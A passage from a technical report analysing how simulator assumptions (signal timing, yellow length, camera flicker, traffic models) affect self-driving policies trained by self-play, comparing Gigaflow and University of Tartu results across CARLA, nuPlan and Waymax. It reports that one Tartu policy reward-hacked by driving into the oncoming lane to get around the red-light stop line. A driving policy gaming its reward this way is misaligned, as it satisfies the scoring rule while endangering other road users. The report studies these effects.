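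Many signals also adjust their green times to traffic. Roundabout Tech's *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals*, a copy of part of California's manual, distinguishes signals with fixed timing from those that respond to vehicles on some or all approaches. On fast rural roads, detectors well ahead of the junction help keep the signal from turning yellow just as a car approaches.

*Yellow Change Intervals*, a leaflet from the US Federal Highway Administration, reports that human drivers run reds when the yellow is too short for them to stop safely, and start to treat the yellow as extra green when it is too long. It also reports that well-timed yellows reduce red-light running by 36 to 50% and crashes by 8 to 14%.

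### What simulators do instead

SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, comes closest to engineering practice. SUMO's *Traffic Lights* gives a default cycle of 90 s, with green time split equally between the main directions. SUMO calculates the yellow time from the maximum speed of the incoming roads, so faster roads can have longer yellows. It adds no all-red period unless the user requests one. According to the documentation, these generated timings quite often differ from real ones.

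SUMO can also simulate signals that respond to traffic, with greens of 5 to 50 s. These signals extend a green while cars keep arriving less than 3 s apart. By default, the detector is 2 s of travel from the stop line, which is 28 m at 50 km/h. A car 50 m away, where the choice between stopping and continuing is hardest, has not reached the detector, so it cannot extend the green.

CARLA's signals usually default to 10 s of green, 3 s of yellow and 2 s of red, and *Customizing maps* notes that users can change the timing only through CARLA's Python interface. A fixed 3 s yellow is slightly short at 50 km/h and much too short on faster roads. At 70 km/h, a car with a 1 s delay and 3 m/s² of braking needs 82 m to stop, but it reaches the line before red only if it is within 58 m when the light turns yellow. If the car is in the 24 m between those distances, the policy can avoid the red-light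 penalty only by braking harder.

Whether CARLA gives green to one approach at a time depends on the version and possibly on the map. In version 0.9.9, according to CARLA's *Actors and blueprints* documentation, one light goes through green, yellow and red while the others stay red, and then the next light starts. With the default durations, each approach to a four-way junction gets 10 s of green a minute. The CARLA code reference describes a newer design in which each junction has a list of controllers, one of which is current at any time. In OpenDRIVE, the map format that CARLA uses, one controller can cover several lights, so facing approaches could share a green if the map groups their lights under one controller.

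If only one approach has green at a time, a car turning left at a signal never has to yield to oncoming traffic, and a policy can learn that green means the junction is clear. On real roads, a driver turning left on an ordinary round green light has to yield to oncoming cars. SUMO does simulate this conflict, by default on roads with speed limits below 70 km/h.

Self-play simulators are not designed to reproduce real signal timing. Gigaflow randomly sets each light's red phase to between 0.3 and 10 s and its green phase to between 1 and 10 s. It switches off all signals in 20% of episodes, and removes 20% of junctions' signal groups and 20% of individual lights. If these removals are independent, about half of all lights remain, and 5% of those stay green permanently. The Tartu simulator disables all lights in half of its episodes.

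In both simulators, each light changes independently of the others, so two crossing roads can have green at once. A green light therefore means only that the policy will not be penalised for crossing the line, so the policy still has to check for crossing traffic. That habit is useful when another driver runs a red light. The missing lights are more of a concern, because in training a junction with no visible signal has no signal to obey, whereas on the road a lorry may be hiding a red light.

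Cusumano-Towner and colleagues deliberately limited red lights to 10 s. Suppose a policy discounts future rewards by 1% per step and each step lasts 0.3 s, as in Gigaflow's training. Waiting 10 s reduces the value of the rewards ahead by 28%, and waiting 60 s reduces it by 87%. A penalty equal to half their value without the wait would therefore deter the policy from running a 10 s red but not a 60 s one. If reds are short and the penalty is large, the policy never has a reason to run them. The team found that its policies also waited at the much longer reds in benchmarks, so the unrealistically short reds produced more lawful driving than realistic ones might have.

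Scenario files, which developers use to script tests, can also introduce simplifications. OpenSCENARIO is a common standard for these files, and ASAM's *Traffic lights* defines an OpenSCENARIO signal cycle as a list of phases, each with one duration. A script that uses only this list produces a fixed-time signal, so developers must add commands to make the signal respond to traffic. The standard also includes a "non_functional" state for faults such as red and green showing together.

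### Signal states in recorded driving

Recordings contain real signal timing, but the signal colours are often missing or wrong. nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (recorded traffic that Waymax replays) both rely on automatic labelling of the recording car's sensor data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list incorrect and missing signal states among the resulting problems.

Even a small labelling error can matter to a policy that learns by imitation. Suppose 1,000 cars in a dataset cross a stop line, five of them on red, and 5% of the other 995 are mislabelled as crossing on red. The policy then has about 55 examples of cars driving through a red light, of which about 50 are false. If labels are missing instead, the policy may learn to infer the colour from what other cars do, which fails when its own car is first at the line.

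Other traffic can help repair the labels, much as nuPlan infers its signal colours. Cars crossing the line at full speed also suggest that the light for the crossing road is red. Yellow is the hardest colour to restore this way because some drivers brake for it and others legally continue.

The recorded scenarios are also short, lasting 8 to 14 s in nuPlan and Waymax. If a signal has a 90 s cycle, a given approach turns yellow during about one in ten 9 s clips. A policy trained on such clips gets few examples of a complete yellow, even when every label is correct.

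### A yellow of the wrong length

With a 1 s delay and 3 m/s² of braking, the car at 50 km/h needs 46 m to stop, covering 13.9 m before the brakes act and 32.2 m while they do. The formula gives a yellow of 3.3 s. The car can reach the line from up to 41.7 m away during a 3 s yellow, the shortest that the US manual recommends, and from up to 55.6 m away during a 4 s yellow.

A policy trained with a 4 s yellow and rewarded for progress learns to continue from anywhere within 55.6 m of the line when the light turns yellow. If the yellow instead lasts 3 s and the car is 50 m from the line when it begins, the policy continues as it did in training and the car crosses after 3.6 s, 0.6 s into the red. The car could have stopped by braking at only 2.7 m/s², so the violation comes entirely from training with the longer yellow.

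The policy makes this mistake whenever the light turns yellow while the car is between 41.7 and 55.6 m from the line, a stretch the car covers in one second. If the signal turns yellow once every 90 s and the car arrives at a random moment, that happens on about one approach in 90. On a trip with ten such signals, the chance of at least one violation is about 11%. The simulator would never show the problem, and a short road test could easily miss it.

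Whether the late crossing leads to a crash depends on the red clearance interval. The car takes 1.9 s to clear a 20 m junction, so it leaves 2.5 s after its light turned red. With the 1 s clearance calculated above, crossing traffic has had a green light for 1.5 s by then, and a waiting driver who took 1 s to react has been moving for 0.5 s. That is probably a near miss, but a car that arrived at speed just as its light turned green could hit the late car. With the older CARLA cycle's 2 s clearance, the waiting driver would not yet have moved. With SUMO's default of no clearance, crossing traffic would have had a green light for 2.5 s. The simulators therefore differ in how often a late crossing ends in a collision, which affects how strongly training discourages late crossings.

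Training with too short a yellow causes the opposite mistake. Gigaflow's yellows last 1.5 to 2.25 s, so a car at 50 km/h can reach the line before red from at most 31 m away. If a real light with a 3.3 s yellow phase turns yellow when the car is 40 m away, a human driver can continue and cross the line after 2.9 s. A policy trained on Gigaflow's yellows brakes instead, and a driver behind who expects the car to continue may hit it.

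A short yellow makes more sense for a computer than for a person, because the 1 s in the formula is human reaction time. A policy that brakes almost at once needs only 32 m to stop, which corresponds to a yellow of 2.3 s. However, engineers set real yellows for human drivers, and the cars behind the automated one also have human drivers.

Slopes add a further error in Gigaflow, which tracks each car's height but calculates its motion as if the road were flat. On a 6% downhill slope, the same braking effort slows a real car at 2.4 m/s² instead of 3, and stopping from 50 km/h takes 54 m instead of 46. A policy can partly correct for this by braking harder when the car slows less than expected.

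### A yellow of random length

Randomising the yellow prevents the policy from relying on one wrong value, but it can also prevent the policy from learning the right one. Suppose that a yellow lasts between 0.5 and 10 s, with every length equally likely, and that red always follows. The range is the one in the Tartu simulator. Sisask and colleagues specify neither the distribution nor the order of the colours, so those two details are assumptions. The chance that a car x metres from the line at the start of the yellow meets a red if it continues is

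$$p(x) = \frac{x/13.9 - 0.5}{9.5}$$

for distances from about 7 to 139 m. The table compares this with a real signal that has a 3.5 s yellow. The braking column assumes a 1 s delay.

| Distance when yellow starts | Time to reach the line | Chance of red in training | Red at a real 3.5 s signal? | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 1.4 s | 10% | Never | 15.8 m/s² (impossible) |
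| 40 m | 2.9 s | 25% | Never | 3.7 m/s² |
| 60 m | 4.3 s | 40% | Always | 2.1 m/s² |
| 80 m | 5.8 s | 55% | Always | 1.5 m/s² |

In training, the risk rises by about 8 percentage points for every 10 m, whereas at the real signal it jumps from 0 to 100% at 48.6 m. The policy never encounters that jump in training, so something else has to determine where it switches from continuing to stopping.

The balance of rewards determines the distance at which the policy switches from continuing to stopping. If running a red carries a penalty C and stopping carries a penalty d for lost time and comfort, continuing is better in training whenever p(x) is less than d/C. With d/C at 0.5, the policy continues from up to 73 m. At the real signal, it then runs the red whenever the light changes between 48.6 and 73 m ahead, by as much as 1.75 s. With d/C at 0.1, the policy brakes whenever the light changes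 more than 20 m ahead, so it brakes sharply for yellows that it had plenty of time to pass. Only a ratio near 0.3 puts the switch close to the correct distance, and that is a coincidence of the numbers.

The self-play policies receive their penalty weights as an input, so a developer could move the switching point after training by changing the red-light weight. Sisask and colleagues set all the penalty weights to the maximum in testing, which should make their policy more likely to stop early. But the best weight depends on the speed and the length of the yellow, so one setting would not suit every junction.

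The result also depends on the assumption that red follows yellow. If a yellow could change to red, green or off with equal probability, the chance of meeting a red at the first change would fall to 13% at a distance of 60 m and 8% at 40 m. A yellow would then be only a weak warning of red, and many policies would learn to drive through it.

A narrower range would avoid most of these problems. If training drew yellows only from the 3 to 6 s that US guidance recommends, the car would never meet a red from 40 m and would meet one 44% of the time from 60 m. Making the yellow depend on the road's speed, as the formula does, would make the outcome from 60 m more predictable, because the policy could use that speed to predict the yellow.

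### Flicker and false reds

So far, the policy has received the correct colour of the light as an input. A real car has to detect the colour from camera images, and LED signals make this harder. Many LED lamps run on alternating current and pulse twice in every mains cycle, which is 120 times a second in North America and 100 times in Europe. People do not notice because the eye averages the pulses. In bright daylight, however, a camera may expose each frame for less than a millisecond. If the exposure falls between two pulses, the lamp looks dark in that frame.

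The camera's frame rate determines how long the lamp appears dark. At exactly 30 frames a second, the camera catches every fourth pulse at the same point, so a lamp pulsing 120 times a second can look permanently lit or permanently off. At 29.97 frames a second, a common video rate, the timing drifts slowly and the lamp seems to go on and off once every 8.3 s. If the lamp is dark for half of each cycle, it disappears for about 4 s at a time, which is longer than the 3.6 s the car takes to reach the line from 50 m.

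At 29.75 frames a second, the same lamp would seem to flash once a second. Wisconsin's manual sets the rate for real flashing signals at 50 to 60 flashes a minute, so the two would look alike. The difference matters because a driver may proceed after stopping at a flashing red but must wait at a steady one. An exposure of at least 8.3 ms would always catch a pulse, but it would also add blur and overexpose images in bright light.

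Cameras can also produce a red that is not there, for example from a reflection, a brake light or the signal for another lane. How much a policy should trust a red frame follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that the light is red before the frame arrives, d the share of real reds that the camera detects, and f the share of other frames in which it reports a false red. Then

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{red frame}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

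Suppose the light was green a moment ago, so p is only 2%, and d is 95%. If false reds occur in 5% of frames, one red frame means a 28% chance that the light is really red. If they occur in 0.1% of frames, the chance is 95%. The simulator's error rate therefore determines how much the policy learns to trust a single red frame.

A policy can brake too late or too often if the simulator's rate of false reds differs from the car's. Suppose the rewards make braking worthwhile once the chance of a real red exceeds one third. A policy trained with 5% false reds ignores a single red frame and so delays braking, even on a car whose better camera makes that frame 95% reliable. A policy trained with 0.1% false reds brakes at once. On a car with a 5% error rate and ten frames a second, it would brake for a false red about every two seconds while approaching a green light. A policy trained on perfect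 colours, as the Tartu policies were, is even less likely to learn to ignore a red frame.

The calculation also depends on whether errors persist from frame to frame. If f is 5% and the errors in each frame are independent, a second consecutive red frame raises the chance that the light is really red from 28% to 88%, and a third raises it to 99%. Real errors often persist, since a reflection that looks red in one frame usually still does in the next. If a false red has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the second frame raises the chance only to 29%. A simulator that adds independent noise to each frame would therefore train the policy to treat two or three red frames as near-certain evidence of a red light, when on real roads the extra frames add very little evidence.

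Simulated timing also affects p. In Gigaflow, a working light is red roughly 40% of the time. A policy without memory cannot take into account that the light was just green, so its p has to be close to that figure. With p at 40% and f at 5%, a light that appears red in one frame has a 93% chance of being red, compared with 28% for a policy that uses the earlier green. Memory is useful at real signals because a yellow of at least 3 s normally separates green from red, so a sudden jump from green to red is probably a camera error or a yellow that the camera missed. A policy can learn this only if its simulator keeps the colours in their proper order.

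The same calculation shows what can happen when flicker makes a lamp look dark. Suppose half of the signals in a simulator are switched off, and the developer adds flicker that darkens 10% of the frames from working lights. A dark frame then means a 91% chance that the signal is off. On a road with the same flicker, where only one signal in a thousand is off, the chance is 1%. A policy that learned the 91% figure would treat a junction with a flickering red light as if it had no signals.

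### Evidence from trained policies

The two self-play projects provide little direct evidence on these effects. Sisask and colleagues trained both of their policies with the same random timing and perfect signal colours, and did not compare alternatives. Their Transformer policy ran many red lights in CARLA, but they attribute this to how the simulators define a violation and to reward hacking. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their signal randomisation helps significantly in nuPlan, where signal states often contain errors, but they give no figure. The claim is plausible because a policy trained with missing and oddly timed lights should handle faulty labels better, but it concerns benchmark recordings, not a camera on a moving car.

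A team could run a fairly simple direct test by training the same policy with 3 s, 4 s and random yellows, then testing each version at every type of signal. Each time the car entered on red, they would record how far it had been from the line when the yellow began. If the calculations are right, the policy trained on 4 s yellows should fail at 3 s signals mainly between 41.7 and 55.6 m, and the failures of the policy trained on random yellows should shift with its penalty weights. Testing flicker would require varying both the error rate and how long each error lasts.

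## Policies trained in one simulator and tested in another

Researchers can use a second simulator as a substitute for road testing. They train a policy in one simulator and then, without further training, test it in another built by a different team. If the policy fails there, it may have relied on something true only in the first simulator. The test is inexpensive and endangers nobody, and researchers can replay each failure with the exact position of every car and colour of every traffic light.

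A low score in a second simulator does not show which assumption failed, because maps, vehicle motion, traffic and scoring rules usually all differ at once. Someone has to watch the failures and sort them, as the Gigaflow and University of Tartu teams both did. Their training methods were similar, but the Gigaflow policy ran almost no red lights in CARLA, while one of the two Tartu policies ran more than two per kilometre.

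### Gigaflow in three other simulators

Gigaflow ran 1.6 billion km of self-play on eight maps derived from CARLA, with 136 km of road in total. It stretched, sheared and mirrored these maps into 128 variants. Every 0.3 s, the policy picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

Gigaflow randomly varies CARLA's default signal durations and removes many traffic lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that this creates many more distinct traffic patterns and keeps the policy from memorising a small set of maps.

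Random disturbances also make up to 5% of the drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The policy does not learn from these drivers' experience, but it has to drive among them. The program also scales each car's response to throttle and steering by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25, which the policy can observe. In training, it hides 40% of the nearby road-edge points and half of the lane points, both to save memory and to imitate sensor noise.

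The team then tested one policy in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best earlier system in all three:

| Simulator | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

All three scores are out of 100. Waymax has no overall score, so the team defined one. It multiplies the distance driven relative to the recorded drivers, capped at 100%, by the share of scenarios without a collision or a departure from the road.

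nuPlan and Waymax use real streets that the policy had never seen. The CARLA tests were less independent of the training, because Gigaflow had borrowed CARLA's maps and signal durations. In CARLA, the policy also received the exact positions of all road users and a perfect map. The team applied a fix to Waymax's IDM cars. It also removed CARLA pedestrians after a collision, because a bug could leave them in an impossible state and cause further collisions.

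The same driving can earn very different scores depending on the rules. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, which both studies used, the score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle, 0.70 for each red light run and 0.80 for each stop sign run. A car that finishes its route but runs three red lights scores 34 out of 100. Under the revised formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the same drive would score 45. In nuPlan, running the three red lights would not lower the score, so Gigaflow's high nuPlan score does not show whether it stopped at red lights there.

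Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the benchmarks. In CARLA, they trace 33% of infractions to gridlock caused by CARLA's own traffic, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road and do not react to an evasive manoeuvre, and 16% to imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights. Of the 15 nuPlan collisions, nine involved faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car, and two happened after another driver ran a red light. The other four involved the pedestrians on fixed tracks described earlier.

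In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team judged that 104 (55.6%) were unavoidable because of the behaviour of IDM cars, some of which swerved into the ego vehicle. Another 78 (41.7%) were already under way when the scenario began. The team considered the remaining five (2.7%) avoidable and the policy's fault.

The team classified its own policy's failures, and "unavoidable" is a matter of judgement, although it published videos of them all. Replaying the human drivers' recorded paths gives a collision rate of 0.61%, higher than the policy's 0.43%, which supports the team's view of Waymax. That rate is one collision in every 164 eight-second clips, and the drivers did not really crash that often, so most of these collisions must come from errors in the data or the simulator. A benchmark with that many false collisions can't distinguish a very good driver from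 an excellent one. The sample is also small. The scenarios total about 98 hours, so five at-fault collisions amount to one every 20 hours. At an average of 40 km/h, the US rate of police-reported crashes is about one every 20,000 hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, since many of the clips feature difficult interactions and a simulated collision can be a slight overlap of two boxes, but a result of this kind is far from showing human-level safety.

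The policy performed far better in its own simulator. With all cars set to drive cautiously, less noise and CARLA's default signals, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. On CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 routes, it hit another vehicle about once every 14 km. Some increase was to be expected because CARLA stages hazards on those routes. But the 3 million km figure measures how well copies of one cautious policy drive among each other, which is easier than driving among vehicles that follow a script or a policy trained elsewhere.

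### The Tartu study

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained it on the city's high-definition map. The map has 436 km of lanes, and its junctions have up to 16 incoming lanes. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 s and takes place in a square 200 m across. The square contains 32 policy-controlled vehicles, some parked at the start, and up to 48 stationary vehicles and pedestrians on fixed paths. The traffic lights change at random and are off in half the episodes.

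The team trained two kinds of network. The Deep Sets policy condenses its observations into one fixed-size summary and has a memory. The Transformer policy compares the observed objects with one another but uses only the current observation. Each network has about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. After eight to ten days of training on one GPU, the Deep Sets policy had 630 years of driving experience and the Transformer policy had 57, compared with about 9,500 for Gigaflow's policy.

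#### Hidden steering and acceleration errors

To drive in CARLA, policies from the Tartu simulator had to be trained with randomized controls. For each car, the simulator draws a steering gain and an acceleration gain between 0.9 and 1.1, hidden from the policy, and multiplies every action by them. If the policy outputs a steering angle of 10 degrees and the gain is 0.9, the wheels turn 9 degrees. Cars in CARLA do not carry out steering and acceleration commands directly, and policies trained without the gains steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress.

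The likely reason is that a policy trained with exact controls doesn't need to check whether the car turned as far as intended, whereas one trained with hidden gains has to observe the result and correct it. The Transformer has no memory, so it can't work out a car's gain and presumably learned to make small corrections that suit any gain in the range. The result is direct evidence that an assumption about vehicle control can stop a policy from transferring and that randomisation can help, although Sisask and colleagues give no scores for the version without gains. Gigaflow's policy had access to its equivalent factors and still drove well in CARLA, so hiding them isn't the only solution. However, Gigaflow also ran alongside CARLA during the tests to translate between the two simulators, which may have made the controls easier to match.

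#### Scores and infractions in CARLA

The table compares both Tartu policies with Gigaflow's published results on three sets of CARLA routes. CARLA reports infractions per kilometre.

| Routes | Policy | Driving score | Route completed | Red lights run per km | Stop signs run per km | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
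| | Transformer | 29 | 84% | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| | Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 1.18 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| LAV | Gigaflow | 99 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Transformer | 17 | 80% | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| | Deep Sets | 27 | 52% | 1.12 | 1.91 | 0.10 |
| Longest6 | Gigaflow | 92 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| | Transformer | 23 | 67% | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| | Deep Sets | 18 | 36% | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

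The Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did, so its low scores come mostly from breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. The Tartu policies left the route in 45% of the scenarios, for example by turning away when stopped vehicles blocked the path to the next waypoint. They got stuck in 17%, either facing an oncoming car while overtaking or halfway through a tight turn. The team suspects the tight turns were unlike any in Tartu.

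The researchers watched recordings of 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84%, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. They attribute these to the simulators' different definitions of a violation, not to signal timing. The Tartu simulator penalises a car for touching the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. In the other 16%, the car used the oncoming lane to get around the line, the reward hacking described at the start of the report.

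They also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction or none that the car had to deal with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the proper place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. One would expect roughly this pattern from a policy that had learned to avoid collisions but had no separate reason to stop.

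#### Tests with stop lines and pedestrians

A follow-up experiment in the Tartu simulator tested whether the policy used stop lines. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. The Transformer drove both cars. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 encounters.

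This is stronger evidence than the CARLA violations because only one thing changed between the two runs. The policy's observations included the stop lines, but it almost completely ignored them. It avoided collisions because both cars followed the same conventions about who goes first, which a human driver on the main road would not know.

The policy's treatment of pedestrians was also inconsistent. It stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, it stopped in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. The reward had no rule about yielding to pedestrians. By contrast, in 127 of 128 scenarios that started the policy in the wrong lane, it moved to the correct lane before turning, although often only 1 to 3 s before a left turn.

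#### Results in Waymax

In Waymax, the collision rate was 2.20% for the Transformer, 4.32% for the Deep Sets policy and 0.43% for Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures. About 45% came from leaving too little room, by driving too close to the road edge, swinging the rear of the car into it or passing another vehicle too closely. In 20%, a vehicle appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle, a benchmark fault that the Gigaflow team also reported. The Transformer drove 20% farther than the recorded humans in the same time, compared with 7% for Gigaflow. The Waymax score neither rewards nor penalises the extra distance.

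#### Plans

Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies still collide too often and obey traffic rules too inconsistently to drive a real car. They plan to train larger models for longer and to add rewards for specific rules, such as a penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian. They suggest penalising a car for driving through the junction during a red light, whichever lane it came from. They have not found a general way to determine whether a car yielded properly at a stop line, so they may add human driving data to teach this. They also intend to simulate hidden objects and detection errors, because they can realistically assume a perfect map of Tartu but not perfect detection.

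### Why Gigaflow ran so few red lights

The difference in red-light violations surprised the Tartu team because, as far as they could tell, Gigaflow modelled and penalised red lights in much the same way. CARLA applied the same rule to both, so differences in definition do not explain the gap. If the 110 inspected violations are typical, the detours alone account for about 0.35 violations per kilometre on the Leaderboard 1.0 routes, which is still 35 times Gigaflow's total rate.

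Scale is the most obvious difference, but its effect is uncertain. Longer training usually makes a policy better at finding loopholes, as the theory of reward hacking suggests, but it could also teach the policy how dangerous the oncoming lane is and so make the detour less attractive. The Tartu team found in early experiments that larger networks performed little better, but they did not report a run with nearly as much driving as Gigaflow's.

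Maps may also matter. Gigaflow trained on versions of the maps used to test it in CARLA, while the Tartu policies had never seen those maps. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a policy trained in only one CARLA town completed between 0 and 10% of its routes in four others. More varied training seems to reduce this problem. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play system from Applied Intuition, a simulation software company. The team trained separate policies on different datasets and cities, then tested each one on all the others. The scores depended mainly on where the policy was tested and hardly at all on where it had trained. Each result rests on only about 100 scenarios, and the safety score in this comparison did not count red lights.

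Gigaflow's success on nuPlan and Waymo streets also suggests that its general driving does not depend on CARLA's maps. Its behaviour at red lights might, because the only evidence that it stops reliably at them comes from CARLA, whose junctions it had already seen in training. nuPlan's score and the Waymax measures that the team used do not count red-light violations.

The rewards are similar enough to rule out the simple explanation that Gigaflow penalised driving in the oncoming lane more heavily. At the strictest settings, the penalty for driving against the lane's direction is 0.25 points a second in the Tartu simulator. Gigaflow's penalty rises with speed and is 0.275 points a second at 10 m/s. The penalty for a two-second detour would therefore be about half a point in either simulator, compared with 1 point for crossing the line on red. If Gigaflow's lines also span only the incoming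 lane, its strictest drivers had an incentive to go around them too.

The training settings do differ. In the Tartu simulator, half of the drivers had a wrong-way penalty less than a tenth of the maximum, compared with only about a quarter of Gigaflow's drivers at 10 m/s. The detour therefore drew only a small penalty for a larger share of the Tartu drivers. Since one small network controls them all, a habit that increases reward for drivers with low penalties may have spread to those with high penalties, though neither team tested this.

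Gigaflow's near-perfect record at stop signs may simply reflect a training penalty for running them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention such a penalty in their main text, but their detailed reward includes only a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict and could not tell which description was right.

Signal timing may explain more of the violations than the Tartu team allows, including some that they attribute to how a violation is defined. If a junction begins 10 m beyond the stop line, a car driving at 30 km/h takes 1.2 s to reach it. CARLA's default signal allows cars to cross the line during 10 s of green and 3 s of yellow. A car that crosses at a random moment in that time has a 9% chance of still being between the line and the junction when the light turns red. The car would have to pass about 20 signals per kilometre for this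 to happen 1.85 times per kilometre, which is 84% of the Transformer's rate on the Leaderboard 1.0 routes. Few streets have that many signals, so the policy must have been crossing late in the yellow, or stopping just beyond the line, much more often than chance would predict.

Training on the Tartu simulator's random yellows could produce late crossings, as in the earlier calculation. Gigaflow's yellows last at most 2.25 s. A policy that learned to cross within that time reaches the line at least 0.75 s before CARLA's 3 s yellow ends, so it is more likely to be inside the junction when the light turns red. Under CARLA's definition, this difference in timing would lead to a difference in violations. The Tartu team could check this by measuring from its recordings how far each car was from the line when the yellow began.

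### Errors that simulators share

When a policy does well in one simulator and badly in another, either simulator may be the less realistic one. On real roads, a driver who passes the stop line before the light turns red has usually not run the light, so most of the Transformer's violations may be due more to CARLA's rule than to the policy. Testing in more simulators can help to locate the fault. If a failure appears in only one simulator, that simulator is a likely cause, whereas if it appears in all of them, the policy is. *PCLA-Bridge* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents a tool that runs CARLA-trained policies in other simulators without changing them.

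Eight camera-based policies, four of which also use lidar, were tested in two scenes in each of three other simulators. The results varied widely. TransFuser v5 followed its route for 116 and 117 m in MetaDrive, which has simple graphics. The distances were 163 and 24 m in the more realistic AWSIM, and 13 and 42 m in AlpaSim, which reconstructs its images from real drives. Three of the eight policies made no progress along the route in one of the AWSIM scenes. With only two scenes per simulator, differences this large could come from the images, the vehicle physics or a harder route.

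The software that connects a policy to a new simulator can also introduce errors. AlpaSim supplies no lidar data, so the connecting software fills the lidar inputs with zeros. An early version of that software also had a sign error in its handling of the car's position. A developer who missed the sign error could easily have blamed the policy for the result.

Agreement between simulators is even harder to interpret, because they may share the same mistake. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in smart homes, where checking against reality is easier than on a road. All 240 trials of a program switching lights passed in an established simulator, but a camera in a real home recorded 42 failures lasting less than a second. A second simulator gave the same result as the first in every case that both could test. These failures are specific to household lights, but driving simulators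 can also share a mistake. If two simulators let a car brake the instant it receives the command, they will agree on its stopping distance, but a real car will take longer to stop.

Gigaflow's tests share several assumptions with its training. None of the tests requires the policy to work from camera images, although the nuPlan and Waymax recordings contain some real labelling errors. The reactive cars in both nuPlan and Waymax use versions of the IDM, so the two are not independent checks on how the policy would deal with human drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that all their work was in simulation and that developers will need transfer techniques before making claims about real roads.

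nuPlan also does not test the effects of training with random signal timing. Wu and colleagues let each light in their default training change independently at random, much as Gigaflow does, and their policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. But nuPlan does not count red-light violations, so a policy could earn nearly the same score whether or not it had learned what a yellow light means. CARLA counts these violations but has no penalty for braking hard at a yellow light that the car had time to pass. Such a mistake lowers the CARLA score only if it delays the car too much or a vehicle behind runs into it, and whether a collision happens depends on how quickly CARLA's simulated drivers brake.

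## Experiments on the simulated behaviour of other road users

A policy learns partly from the cars around it in training how much room to leave, when to go first and when to stop. If those cars respond to it in ways that human drivers do not, the policy can learn habits that work only around them. Several teams have studied this by training a policy in one kind of traffic and testing it in another within the same simulator. This keeps the maps, vehicle motion and scoring the same, which comparisons between simulators cannot do.

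### What each kind of traffic teaches

In log replay, a car behind the ego vehicle never brakes for it. Suppose two recorded cars went through a yellow light at 50 km/h, the second 20 m behind the first. In the replayed scene, the policy controls the first car and brakes at 3 m/s² to stop at the light. The second car keeps its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle 3.7 s later, with a speed difference of 11 m/s. If the reward penalises every collision, as PufferDrive's does, the policy learns not to stop at a yellow when a car is close behind.

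An IDM car brakes for whatever is directly ahead, with no reaction delay. If the ego vehicle pulls out at 6 m/s, 5 m in front of an IDM car doing 10 m/s, the IDM car brakes at once and needs only 1.6 m/s² to avoid contact. The policy saves time without penalty and learns that 5 m is enough room. A human driver who takes 1 s to react would have only 1 m left and would need to brake at 8 m/s², about the limit on a dry road.

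IDM cars react much less to other cars at junctions than when following one, because the formula ignores any car that is not directly ahead. *nuPlan-R* shows an IDM car turning along the centre of its lane into the ego vehicle's path, whereas a simulated driver trained on recordings adjusts its turn in the same situation. A policy trained among IDM cars may therefore rely too much on the car behind to make room for it, and too little on a car crossing its path to do so.

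In self-play, the cars can settle on any rule for who goes first, as long as they all follow it. Suppose the ego vehicle needs to turn left across the path of an oncoming car and reaches the junction slightly earlier. If the cars have learned that the earlier one goes first, the oncoming car slows down and the turn succeeds. On the road, the oncoming human driver has the right of way and expects the turning car to wait, so both cars go. Cars driven by the Tartu policy had a similar habit, often giving way on the main road to cars on a side road.

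### Policies moved to unfamiliar traffic

Learned policies tend to do best in the kind of traffic they trained in. *CaRL* (2025) reports tests on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, with replayed cars and with IDM cars. Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating recordings, scored 90 among replayed cars and 83 among IDM cars. The paper's own policy, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 and 90.6, so a drop that large is not inevitable. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies against replayed cars, and these caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of cases among replayed cars but in 0.8 to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove all the cars.

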